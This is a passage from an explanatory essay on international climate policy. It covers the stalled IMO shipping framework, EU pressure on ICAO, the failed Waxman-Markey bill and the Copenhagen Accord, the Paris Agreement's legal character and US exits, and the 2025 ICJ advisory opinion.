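The framework's supporters needed two-thirds of the votes at a special session in October 2025 to adopt it formally. A week before the session, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation threatened countries that supported the framework with visa restrictions on ships' crews, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. At the session, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large merchant fleets, abstained.

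The draft had hardly changed since April, so the American threats are probably the main reason it lost its majority. They can't explain all the opposition, because Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had already voted against the draft in April. Some governments also had doubts about how the fund would spend its money.

Talks resumed in 2026, and the framework was still largely intact after a round in September, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that later that autumn several delegations argued that the pollution treaty could not include mandatory payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December for a vote on adoption but did not hold one. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity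 could complicate implementing the rules.

Delegates instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

The outline is weaker than the original design. It replaces the two targets with one that would split in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the size of the cuts open. It also lets shipowners who miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. Most countries had supported the original design, including the EU, China and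 Brazil, but that was not enough to get it adopted.

### Did European pressure work?

The main evidence that the EU forced ICAO to act is timing. In 1997, governments gave ICAO the job of limiting aviation emissions, but it had adopted no global charge when the EU's rule took effect in 2012. In October 2013, less than a year after the EU backed down, ICAO's members agreed to design a global scheme by 2016, and they met the deadline. The EU had made its suspension of the rule conditional on such a scheme, and airlines preferred one global system to separate regional ones.

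The industry's behaviour in 2026 supports this view. Brazzola observes that airlines had until recently regarded CORSIA as inadequate, but began calling for a stronger version when the EU was about to decide whether to extend its own system. ICAO might have produced some scheme anyway, since the Paris Agreement had built support for climate action by 2016, but probably not as quickly.

The EU's influence on shipping is harder to establish. Since 2024 its emissions trading system has covered half the emissions from voyages between EU ports and the rest of the world, and this has met far less opposition than its 2012 charge on international flights. The shipping charge gives shipowners a reason to want a global rule. The International Chamber of Shipping, their trade body, wants IMO measures to replace regional charges, and the European Commission has proposed a review to avoid double payment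 if the IMO adopts a charge. But Pacific island states had campaigned for a global levy before the EU charged ships, so the IMO framework can't be purely a response to European pressure.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the weakness of these schemes. China and the US made the EU suspend its aviation rule before CORSIA existed, so the EU had less to bargain with when ICAO negotiated the details. Brazzola describes CORSIA as close to the most that ICAO's members can agree on. The 5,000 km limit suggests that the EU still expects retaliation. Even without threats, though, a scheme that needed broad support from airlines and from countries with fast-growing aviation would probably have been cheap and lenient.

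In shipping, the EU didn't have to act alone, since the IMO can adopt rules by a two-thirds vote and more than two-thirds backed the framework in April 2025. But the US could threaten each supporter separately, and a small country that lost access to American ports would bear the whole loss itself, while every country would share the framework's benefits.

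## The failed American climate bill of 2009 and the Copenhagen summit

On 26 June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap national greenhouse gas emissions. The bill would have created the kind of American carbon market that the European Commission's plan for a joint market relied on. While it was pending in the Senate, President Obama went to the Copenhagen climate summit, where many governments wanted a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. He could offer only what he expected Congress to pass. The Senate abandoned the bill in July 2010 without voting on it.

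### The Waxman-Markey bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, would have created a cap-and-trade system like the EU's. The cap was to start in 2012 at 3 per cent below 2005 emissions, then fall to 17 per cent below by 2020, 42 per cent by 2030 and 83 per cent by 2050. Because American emissions had grown since 1990, the 2020 target was only about 4 per cent below 1990 levels. Clinton's negotiators at Kyoto had accepted a 7 per cent cut by an earlier date.

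Obama had proposed auctioning every allowance. To get the bill through committee, its sponsors agreed to give most of them away, as Kreutzer, Loris and colleagues (2009) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describe in *The Economic Consequences of Waxman-Markey*. Electric utilities would have received almost 44 per cent of the allowances in the first two years. Carmakers would have received 3 per cent, and industries with foreign competitors 15 per cent from 2014. In 2020 the government would still have given away 83 per cent, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households From the Cap-and-Trade Provisions of H.R. 2454* (2009). By 2035 it would have sold about 70 per cent.

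Electricity and gas distributors would have had to pass the value of their free allowances on to customers, so part of the giveaway would have protected households and businesses from higher bills.

From 2020, the bill would also have required importers of goods such as steel from countries without comparable climate policies to buy allowances, unless the president and Congress agreed to waive the rule. This addressed the concern behind the Senate's 1997 resolution that American factories would lose business to countries without emission limits. Obama disliked the provision and warned against sending protectionist signals.

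Even with these concessions, 44 Democrats voted against the bill. Eight Republicans voted for it, and it would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides.

### What the bill would have cost

Members of Congress had very different estimates of what the bill would cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the net cost in 2020 at $175 per household. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated $80 to $111, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New EPA and CBO Estimates Refute Claims That House Climate Bill Would Impose Large Costs*. The Heritage Foundation predicted that the economy would lose $9.4 trillion between 2012 and 2035.

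| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | Gross cost per household, 2020 | $890 |
| CBO | Net cost per household, 2020 | $175 |
| EPA | Net cost per household | $80–111 |
| Heritage | Loss of GDP per family of four, 2020 | $1,870 |
| Heritage | Average yearly loss of GDP, 2012–2035 | $393 billion |

The CBO began with the $110 billion a year that allowances, offset credits and cleaner production would cost. Most of this would have moved money between Americans. If a power company pays $28 for an allowance and the government gives the $28 to a poor household, the country is no poorer. Subtracting about $88 billion of such transfers left $22 billion. Most of that would have gone abroad, for foreign offset credits and aid, and only about $5 billion was the direct cost of using less fossil fuel. Households in the poorest fifth would have gained about $40 a year, while those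 in the middle fifth would have lost $235.

Heritage instead simulated the whole economy, in which higher energy prices reduce investment, output and jobs. *CBO Grossly Underestimates Cost of Cap and Trade* (Kreutzer, Loris and Campbell, 2009) argued that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had done accounting rather than economic analysis. This was a fair criticism of the $175 estimate, which the CBO had noted left out any fall in GDP. But the CBO also estimated that fall separately, at 0.25 to 0.75 per cent in 2020, or $35 billion to $105 billion in an economy the size of America's in 2009 (about $14 trillion). Heritage's own figure for 2020 was $161 billion. The two estimates of lost GDP in 2020 were therefore much closer than the headlines suggested.

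They differed more about later years. In Heritage's model, the allowance price rises each year to the level needed to bring emissions down to that year's cap, and it passes $120 by 2035. The CBO assumed that companies would cut emissions more than required early on and save the spare allowances, which makes the price rise more smoothly. Heritage's approach seems too pessimistic, because companies that expect a price of $120 have a strong reason to save allowances that cost $28.

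Meng (2016) compared the share prices of companies just above and just below the cut-off for free allowances, and inferred that investors expected a price of $5 to $19 a tonne. This suggests that investors expected the cap to cost less than even the CBO had estimated, although the inference depends on their having understood a complicated rule.

None of these figures includes the benefit of a cooler climate. Heritage's analysts cited a calculation that the bill would lower temperatures by at most two-tenths of a degree by 2100. Almost any country that cuts emissions alone faces the same objection that its cuts would have little effect, which is a reason to want a treaty.

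### Why the Senate dropped it

A simple majority can pass a law in the Senate, but ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 opponents can block it. Blocking a treaty takes 34. Unlike a treaty, a law also needs the approval of the House, which had already passed the climate bill.

The Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 Senate seats for part of 2009. They lost the sixtieth after Senator Ted Kennedy died that August and a Republican won his seat in January 2010. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists other common explanations for the bill's failure: Obama had put health care first, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was growing. Unemployment was also close to 10 per cent. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican helping to write a Senate version,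 left the talks in April 2010. On 22 July the majority leader, Harry Reid, announced that he did not have the votes.

Even with 60 seats, Democrats would probably not have passed the bill, because senators often put their states' industries ahead of their party when they vote. A senator of either party from Wyoming or Ohio is likely to oppose carbon pricing.

### How much difference lobbying made

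Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill. Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect of this lobbying in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*. They first needed to identify which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, without relying on the companies' public statements.

Meng and Rode used a prediction market, where people bet on whether cap and trade would become law, to estimate how the bill's passage would affect the value of listed companies that had lobbied on it. The price of a bet indicates the probability that traders give to the event. If that probability rises by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall by 0.5 per cent more than expected from the rest of the market, passage would reduce the company's value by about 5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.1). Meng and Rode compared these estimates with the companies' lobbying records.

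Companies with more at stake spent more. The expected winners, including General Electric, spent about as much as the expected losers, including Marathon Oil and Ford. But when Meng and Rode fitted the data to a game-theoretic model of lobbying, the expected losers' spending had more effect. They calculated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Chicago institute where Rode worked, puts the chance at 55 per cent without lobbying and 42 per cent with it. An earlier estimate put the global cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion, and 13 per cent of this is about $60 billion (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*).

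The share-price method is a clever way to identify winners and losers. The 13-point estimate is less certain, because it comes from a model of a single bill and nobody can observe how the Senate would have behaved without lobbyists. The model also doesn't explain why the losers were more effective. Even if the estimate is right, the bill would have had little better than an even chance without any lobbying.

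Meng and Rode suggest giving free allowances to the companies most likely to fight a bill. The Waxman-Markey bill already gave away most of its allowances, so their advice amounts to targeting them better. It would also reward companies for opposing the bill, which other companies would soon notice.

### The American offer at Copenhagen

Kyoto's first targets ran out in 2012, and COP15 in Copenhagen, from 7 to 18 December 2009, was the deadline for deciding what would follow them. Bodansky (2010) recalls in *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* that the unofficial slogan was "seal the deal". But by November, Obama and other leaders were saying they expected only a political agreement.

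The White House announced before the summit that it would offer a cut "in the range of" 17 per cent below 2005 levels by 2020, the figure in the House bill. In the formal submission, the US climate envoy, Todd Stern, described the target as "in conformity with anticipated U.S. energy and climate legislation" and promised to report the final number once there was a law (Stern 2010). A footnote also gave the bill's targets for later years.

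Obama had avoided Clinton's mistake at Kyoto, where the US accepted a target with no prospect of approval at home. But his caution left other governments bargaining over a US target that the Senate could still change or reject. Canada's target was uncertain too, because Canada had tied it to whatever the US enacted (Rajamani, 2010).

### What the other governments wanted

The EU wanted a binding treaty that covered all the major emitters. It had already written a 20 per cent cut below 1990 levels into law and offered to cut 30 per cent if other countries made comparable efforts. The law made the lower offer credible, but that credibility gave the EU little influence over countries that did not want to be bound.

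China offered to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. India offered 20 to 25 per cent, excluding agriculture. Such targets allow emissions to grow with the economy. If China's economy grew by 8 per cent a year for those 15 years, it would become 3.2 times as large, and China could meet its target even if its emissions rose by 74 to 90 per cent.

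China and India both insisted that their plans were domestic. In letters quoted in *China and India inform UNFCCC on mitigation actions* (Raman, 2010), China described its actions as "voluntary in nature", and India said its own would "not have a legally binding character".

China, India, Brazil and South Africa wanted binding targets for rich countries. According to The Financial Express' *Rich countries need to slash carbon pollution to over 40pc* (2009), they had drafted a text in Beijing that would have required rich countries to cut emissions by more than 40 per cent from 1990 levels. The American offer amounted to a cut of about 4 per cent from the same baseline. India and China had far lower emissions per person than the US, so their refusal to accept binding limits was easier to defend. But they would still have refused even if the Senate had passed the climate bill in time, and 67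 senators would be unlikely to have approved a treaty that didn't bind India and China.

### The Copenhagen Accord

On the last day of the summit, Obama settled the main terms with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa in a meeting that included no European leader. One of the hardest points was an American demand that other countries be able to check China's progress. China softened its position after Secretary of State Hillary Clinton backed a goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Many poorer governments did not want to lose that money.

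UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) let each government set its own pledge. It ends with two blank tables, one for Annex I countries to enter their 2020 emission targets by 31 January 2010 and the other for developing countries to list their planned actions. The agreement had no formula for deciding how much each country should do and no penalty for doing less.

A draft decision had set the aim of completing "a legally binding instrument" the following year, but the phrase disappeared before the final session. C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a summary by an American climate think tank, records that the US was among the countries that asked to restore it, while India and Saudi Arabia opposed it. This doesn't prove that the Senate would have ratified such a treaty, because the Americans risked little by asking if they expected India to refuse.

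The conference could not adopt the Copenhagen Accord because decisions needed consensus, and Venezuela, Sudan, Bolivia and Nicaragua objected that a small group had written it in private. After an all-night session, the parties agreed to "take note" of it. By 10 February 2010, more than 90 countries, which together produced over 80 per cent of world emissions, had nevertheless submitted pledges or asked to join.

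*Implications of the Copenhagen Accord for Global Climate Governance* describes the result as the American "pledge and review" approach and judges it as much a capitulation as a compromise. Bodansky is more positive because large developing countries had listed their climate plans in an international document for the first time and accepted some outside scrutiny of them. In his view, this began to break down the division between Annex I and other countries. But he accepts that the pledges were too small to meet the Accord's own goal of keeping warming below 2 degrees.

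The US met its 17 per cent target in 2020 without the law, in large part because of the pandemic and because cheap natural gas had replaced coal.

### Must the law come first?

Between 1989 and 2011, American presidents signed 11 major environmental treaties that the US did not ratify. Bang, Hovi and Sprinz explain this pattern in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements* (2012). Besides 67 Senate votes for the treaty itself, most such treaties need enabling legislation, which gives American agencies the power to carry them out. Passing that legislation takes 60 senators to end a filibuster and usually 218 members of the House.

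A president can easily tell when a treaty has 90 supporters in the Senate or only 20. Mistakes happen when support is just short of one of the thresholds. Senate votes are hard to predict because party discipline is weak and a single member can delay a bill at as many as six stages. Some treaties, including Kyoto, never came close to having enough support. Bang and colleagues think presidents sign these for the credit, at little political risk, because they serve a fixed term and stay in office if Congress rejects their policies, whereas a prime minister who lost such an important vote might have to resign.

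Before 1990 the US ratified environmental treaties more readily, because it often had stricter laws than other countries and a treaty mainly required them to catch up. Congress had no new law to fight over, and American companies that already followed strict rules could gain if their competitors had to follow them too. Bang and colleagues therefore see two ways to win the Senate's support for a climate treaty. The treaty can require almost nothing, as the UNFCCC did, or the US can legislate first and then seek a treaty modelled on its own law. They consider the second route unlikely, because it requires both an American climate law and foreign governments willing to copy it.

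The history fits the argument for passing a domestic law before a treaty, but the order may partly reflect Congress's existing willingness to deal with a problem. A senator who would reject a treaty in order to protect coal jobs will reject a climate bill for the same reason. However, sponsors of a domestic law can win support with free allowances and local exceptions, whereas senators can't rewrite a treaty. Once the law has passed, a matching treaty adds little cost at home. Congress followed this order when it limited HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, in 2020, before the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment.

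### Regulation and subsidies instead of a cap

Without a climate law, Obama turned to the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act. On 7 December 2009, the day the Copenhagen summit opened, the EPA issued the endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that these gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding became the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars and, later, power stations.

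A president can issue rules on power station emissions without the votes of 60 senators, but the next president can start to undo them the same way. Obama's 2015 plan for power stations never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it and the first Trump administration repealed it. In 2024 President Biden's EPA required coal-fired and some gas-fired stations to capture part of their carbon dioxide.

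Biden also secured the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised wind and solar power, electric cars and other clean technology. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 under a procedure for budget bills that avoids the 60-vote requirement. Congress can use this procedure to change taxes and spending, but not to impose a measure such as an emissions cap. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and won by the same margin, to end the subsidies for electric cars and phase out most of those for wind and solar power. If Waxman-Markey had passed, the 60-vote requirement that blocked it would probably have protected its emissions cap from a similar reversal.

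On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding for vehicles. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases. It also called limits on vehicle emissions futile, which is close to the free rider's argument that one country's cuts make no difference. States including Massachusetts and California sued. In July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, saying that the EPA had replaced its analysis of futility after the public's chance to comment had passed. The case was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). In the blog post *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, suspects that the case will continue until 2029, when a Democrat might take office.

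The EPA then repealed many of the 2024 limits on power stations, and environmental groups and states challenged that decision in September and October. The Environmental Defense Fund, which is also suing over the endangerment finding, estimates that the repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2047.

The administration's legal position is awkward. In a separate Supreme Court case, argued on 5 October, oil companies want to stop the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, from suing them for climate damage. The Justice Department supports the companies and argues that regulating greenhouse gases is the EPA's job, not the states'. In *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, Chemnick (2026) points out the conflict. The department can still argue that the Constitution leaves such matters to the federal government even when the government chooses not to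 act, but Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Chemnick that this argument is now weaker.

If the courts find only that the EPA made procedural mistakes, the agency can try the repeal again. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, no later president could restore the limits without a new law from Congress.

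## The Paris Agreement and targets that each country sets for itself

The Paris Agreement requires every party to set itself a climate target, but not to meet it. Governments adopted it at COP21 on 12 December 2015, giving a treaty basis to the kind of pledges they had made at Copenhagen. To take effect, it needed 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of world emissions. It met both thresholds and entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

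### Duties and recommendations

The parties to the Paris Agreement share the goal of holding warming to "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party writes and submits its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The agreement does not divide the necessary cuts among countries.

The verbs in the *Paris Agreement* usually indicate how firm each provision is. "Shall" creates a duty, as it does in the UNFCCC, while "should" only makes a recommendation. Lawyers disagree about "will".

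| Article | What it covers | Verb | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Limiting warming to well below 2°C, if possible to 1.5°C | "aims to" | Shared goal |
| 4.2 | Preparing, submitting and maintaining a pledge that the country intends to achieve | "shall" | Duty |
| 4.2 | Pursuing measures at home that aim to achieve the pledge | "shall" | Duty to try, not to succeed |
| 4.3 | Making each pledge stronger than the last and as ambitious as possible | "will" | Disputed |
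| 4.4 | Absolute targets for the whole economy in developed countries | "should" | Recommendation |
| 4.9 | Submitting a pledge every five years | "shall" | Duty |
| 9.1 | Money from developed countries for developing ones | "shall" | Duty, but with no amount |
| 13.7 | Reporting emissions and progress towards the pledge | "shall" | Duty |

Most countries report every two years under common rules, with some flexibility for poorer ones. Outside experts review the reports, and each government then discusses its progress with the others. The experts look at how a country is carrying out its pledge, but they are not allowed to judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough.

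Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a global stocktake. It assesses their collective progress, so it doesn't single out countries that have done too little. Governments must take its results into account in their next pledges, but they choose their own targets.

Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can take up a case if a country fails to submit a pledge or a required report, but it can't examine what the pledge contains. It may offer advice, recommend a plan or state publicly that the country failed to submit the document. The Paris negotiators gave up less than it might seem by not copying Kyoto's enforcement branch, which looked far more powerful, because a country could escape that branch's main penalty by refusing a second target.

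Countries record their pledges in a public registry rather than in the treaty, so a government can replace its own without asking the other parties to agree to an amendment. Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", and it doesn't mention weakening one.

### The American pledges

On 31 March 2015 the US submitted a pledge to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025. The submission listed the laws that the government would use, chiefly the Clean Air Act, which it was already applying to cars and power stations. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, thought these laws were enough to meet the target, while C2ES thought they would fall short. When President Obama brought the US into the agreement in September 2016, the submission became the first American NDC.

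President Biden replaced the earlier US target in April 2021 with one for 2030. The first global stocktake, in December 2023, found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require world emissions to fall by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, relative to 2019, and that countries were not yet on track. In December 2024 the US submitted its target for 2035.

| Submitted | Cut from 2005 levels | Average yearly cut since the previous target, as a share of 2005 emissions |
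|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 26–28% by 2025 | 1.3–1.4% (since 2005) |
| April 2021 | 50–52% by 2030 | 4.8% |
| December 2024 | 61–66% by 2035 | 2.2–2.8% |

Each of the three US pledges was stronger than the one before, as Article 4.3 expects. But if the US met all three, it would cut its emissions more slowly after 2030 than in the five years before. The agreement has no rule for how much stronger a new pledge must be, and no other government had to approve the US targets. Less than six weeks after the third pledge was submitted, the Trump administration gave notice that the US was leaving the agreement.

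### Why governments chose self-set targets

The talks that led to Paris began in Durban in 2011. The EU, the US, the small island states and the poorest countries wanted a new legal agreement. India insisted on keeping open the possibility of a decision by the parties, which would generally have had no legal force. The conference ran more than 36 hours over time before agreeing to work towards "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Bodansky, in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, points out that the last option had no accepted meaning. This made it a good compromise, since each side could interpret it as it liked.

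Two years later, in Warsaw, the parties decided to call the future pledges "contributions" instead of "commitments". Werksman (2020), in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, says they picked the word because it was "devoid of meaning". Werksman, who was a lead negotiator for the EU, thinks the choice made binding targets less likely but a binding agreement more likely.

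China and India still would not accept targets imposed by others. Like the US, they had rejected Kyoto-style limits, so a duty to "achieve" one's pledge was never realistic. More than 300 million people in India were not connected to the electricity grid, and the government feared that a climate treaty would hold back development. Being able to set its own target removed most of that fear.

The US could not accept being bound more tightly than China, and Werksman says the EU and other industrialised countries shared this political constraint. If China refuses a binding target and the rich countries refuse to be bound more tightly than China, neither side will accept one. Countries would therefore probably have chosen to set their own targets even if the US Senate had supported climate treaties.

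Governments were just as careful in other parts of the agreement. Many donor countries would not or could not promise specific sums in advance. Vulnerable countries didn't want firm duties to prepare for climate damage, because donors might turn these into conditions for aid.

The EU still tried to make the pledges as firm as it could by proposing a duty to "implement" them, which would have required countries to carry out their plans but not to guarantee the result. The Americans thought this was too close to a duty to achieve the pledges. They settled on the second sentence of Article 4.2, under which parties must pursue measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their pledges. Werksman explains that the EU could accept this because the Obama administration was working hard to meet its non-binding Copenhagen target, and the new wording would bind later administrations to make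 the same effort. The next administration announced within five months of taking office that it would leave the agreement.

### Avoiding a vote in the Senate

Obama could not expect 67 votes for a climate treaty in a Senate with a Republican majority. But a president can also join an international agreement alone, as an "executive agreement", if existing legislation, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers provide the authority. International law treats the two kinds of agreement alike. David Wirth (2016), in *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code*, gives a count of about 17,300 executive agreements between 1939 and 2013, compared with about 1,100 treaties that went through the Senate. (Wirth is a law professor, not the Clinton official Tim Wirth.)

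According to Werksman, negotiators thought the text had to meet three conditions. It had to fall within the president's general powers over foreign policy. It could not go beyond what was necessary to carry out the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992. And the president had to be able to implement it under existing laws. A binding emissions target might have failed the third condition, because Obama would have needed new legislation if his existing powers were too weak to meet the target.

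In October 2014 the Obama administration's climate envoy, Todd Stern, openly described an agreement in which countries would be legally required to submit a plan for cutting emissions, but the plan's content would not be binding. A year later the State Department wrote to Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was "not seeking an agreement in which parties take on legally binding emissions targets".

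The final draft, released on 12 December 2015, nearly broke that promise. Under Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by adopting absolute targets for their whole economies, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. Secretary of State John Kerry said that every earlier draft had used different wording, and that Obama could not support the agreement unless "shall" was changed back.

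In *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, Lederman recounts reports that the French hosts warned against reopening the text because India and others wanted changes too. Eventually the French took responsibility for what they called a clerical error, and the UN secretariat restored "should" along with some largely cosmetic corrections. News reports blamed tired staff. Werksman puts the word "error" in quotation marks. The delegates then adopted the agreement by acclamation.

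Even with "shall", the US could have chosen the size of its target. But it would have had a legal duty to maintain a target for the whole economy, while Obama's powers came from separate laws on areas such as vehicles and power stations. Wirth thinks this explains the American alarm, though he accepts that the lawyers may have been too cautious. The draft would also have imposed a duty on rich countries but only made a recommendation to poor ones, a feature of Kyoto that the Senate had voted against in 1997.

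The members of Congress who still wanted a Senate vote had some historical support for their position. George H. W. Bush's administration had assured the Senate that later agreements with binding targets would be submitted for its approval, and the Foreign Relations Committee had written this expectation into its 1992 report on the UNFCCC.

A committee's report has no legal force, and the Senate didn't make its consent to the UNFCCC depend on the committee's expectation. More importantly, the Paris Agreement has no binding targets. Its binding duties are mostly procedural, and others, such as the duty to pursue domestic measures, largely repeat the UNFCCC. This legal argument seems good enough, but relying on it left the agreement without any vote of support from Congress.

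### Two exits and one return

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement. A country can't give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and its exit takes effect a year after notice. The first US exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and the US was a party again from 19 February 2021. In January 2025 Trump gave notice a second time. The three years had already passed, so only the one-year wait applied, and the US was out on 27 January 2026. Its departure from the UNFCCC is due to take effect on 27 February 2027.

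Joining by executive act made all of this easy. Werksman argues that an agreement is more likely to survive changes of government if more than one branch has approved it. The American record only partly supports this. During Trump's first term, the United States stayed in the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved, but left the Paris Agreement. Trump is now leaving the UNFCCC too, without asking the Senate, so a Senate vote on Paris in 2016 might only have delayed the American exit.

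People have long disputed whether a president acting alone may withdraw the US from a Senate-approved treaty. The Constitution sets out how the US makes treaties but has no rule for ending them. Defenders of the president's power point out that presidents run foreign policy and have often ended treaties on their own. The UNFCCC also has a withdrawal clause, which the Senate accepted when it approved the text.

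Opponents reply that a ratified treaty is part of the law of the land. A president has a duty to carry out the law and can't repeal a statute alone, and they think the same should apply to a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought it was a political question that courts should leave alone. Congress can try to settle the matter for a particular treaty, as it did in 2023 when it barred the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. It has passed no such law for the UNFCCC.

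This objection is weak when applied to the Paris Agreement, because it is hard to explain why Trump could not leave on his own authority if Obama could join that way.

The US will find it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement next time, because only parties to the UNFCCC can join. A president who takes office in January 2029 would first have to rejoin the UNFCCC, unless the US has cancelled its withdrawal by then. Some legal scholars think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, because the Senate never revoked it, and that a president could use it to rejoin at once. Others think the consent covered a single act of joining and expires when the country leaves. No court has decided the question.

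If rejoining the UNFCCC requires a new Senate vote, 34 senators could keep the US out of both the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement. Obama's legal case for joining Paris also relied on the UNFCCC, because he was supposedly just implementing a treaty that the Senate had approved. A president could not use that argument if the US were no longer a party to the UNFCCC.

### Is the agreement legally binding?

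Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, called the Paris Agreement "essentially a statement of good intentions". She thought a treaty needs enforceable rules, sanctions and ratification by parliaments. Richard Falk, another leading international lawyer, called the agreement voluntary.

Bodansky replies that this confuses whether an agreement is binding with whether anyone can enforce it. A written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, and the Paris Agreement has articles on ratification and withdrawal that would make no sense otherwise. Bodansky considers the agreement a treaty that mixes duties, recommendations and statements of hope.

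Werksman agrees with this but reads the second sentence of Article 4.2, on pursuing domestic measures, as a specific duty on each country to take identifiable steps towards its own pledge. Bodansky is doubtful. The parties have to "pursue" measures, not implement them, and lawyers generally concluded that similar wording in the UNFCCC about an "aim" created no duty. The sentence also refers to "Parties" instead of "each Party", so the duty may be collective.

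A government that submits a pledge and then does nothing about it has broken the Paris Agreement, on Werksman's reading. Bodansky's reading would make it much harder to show that this particular government had broken the agreement, as long as it kept filing its reports.

Supporters of binding duties expect governments to take them more seriously than non-binding ones, even if nobody can punish a breach, and to think worse of other governments that break them. Officials and campaigners can also cite treaty duties in domestic debates. But governments that worry about breaking a promise may promise less or stay out of the treaty. Bodansky thinks far fewer countries would have made pledges at Copenhagen if these had been binding.

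There is no good evidence on whether making an agreement legally binding makes it more effective, because researchers would need to compare agreements that were alike in everything except their legal form. Publicity may have some of the same effect as a legal obligation. Bodansky gives the example of the Helsinki declaration of 1975, which was explicitly not binding. Its regular review conferences still drew attention to human rights in the Soviet bloc and gave campaigners there something to organise around.

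### The International Court of Justice opinion of 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. Law students from Pacific island countries had started the campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu took it to the UN General Assembly, which made the request in March 2023. According to *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (Le Moli, 2026), 132 states co-sponsored the request. All 15 judges agreed on the answer. The opinion is advisory, so it interprets the law but does not bind any state.

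Some governments had told the court that the content of a pledge was entirely up to them. In the published opinion, the judges rejected this argument. They read "will" in Article 4.3 as a requirement, so each pledge must be more demanding than the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. Bodansky had instead classed "will" among the verbs that merely express goals or expectations.

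The judges also treated 1.5°C as the agreement's main goal, because the parties had committed to it in later decisions, including one at Glasgow in 2021. They concluded that the pledges together must be capable of meeting that goal. How much a particular country must offer depends on its past emissions, level of development and other circumstances.

The court agreed with Werksman about the duty to carry out a pledge. It held that each country bears this duty separately and must make its best efforts, with measures "reasonably capable" of achieving its pledge. A government breaks the law if it submits a pledge and does nothing, but not if it tries hard and misses its target.

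The phrase "taken together" is the weak point. Suppose ten countries emit 10 units each and have to cut a total of 43. If each pledges to cut 3, they will cut only 30. The ten have failed as a group, but each government can say that 3 was its fair share and that countries with a longer history of emissions owe the missing 13. The court listed the factors that matter but did not say how much weight each should get. It did find that states have a duty to cooperate on concrete emission targets or on a method for calculating each country's contribution, which governments have been trying to agree on since 1992.

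The court went further than many governments wanted on the consequences of breaking the rules. It said a court with jurisdiction could order a country to replace an inadequate pledge. Any party to the climate treaties can complain that another has broken its main duties to cut emissions, even if it has suffered no harm. A country that wants compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its own losses, which will be difficult because nearly every country has contributed to the warming.

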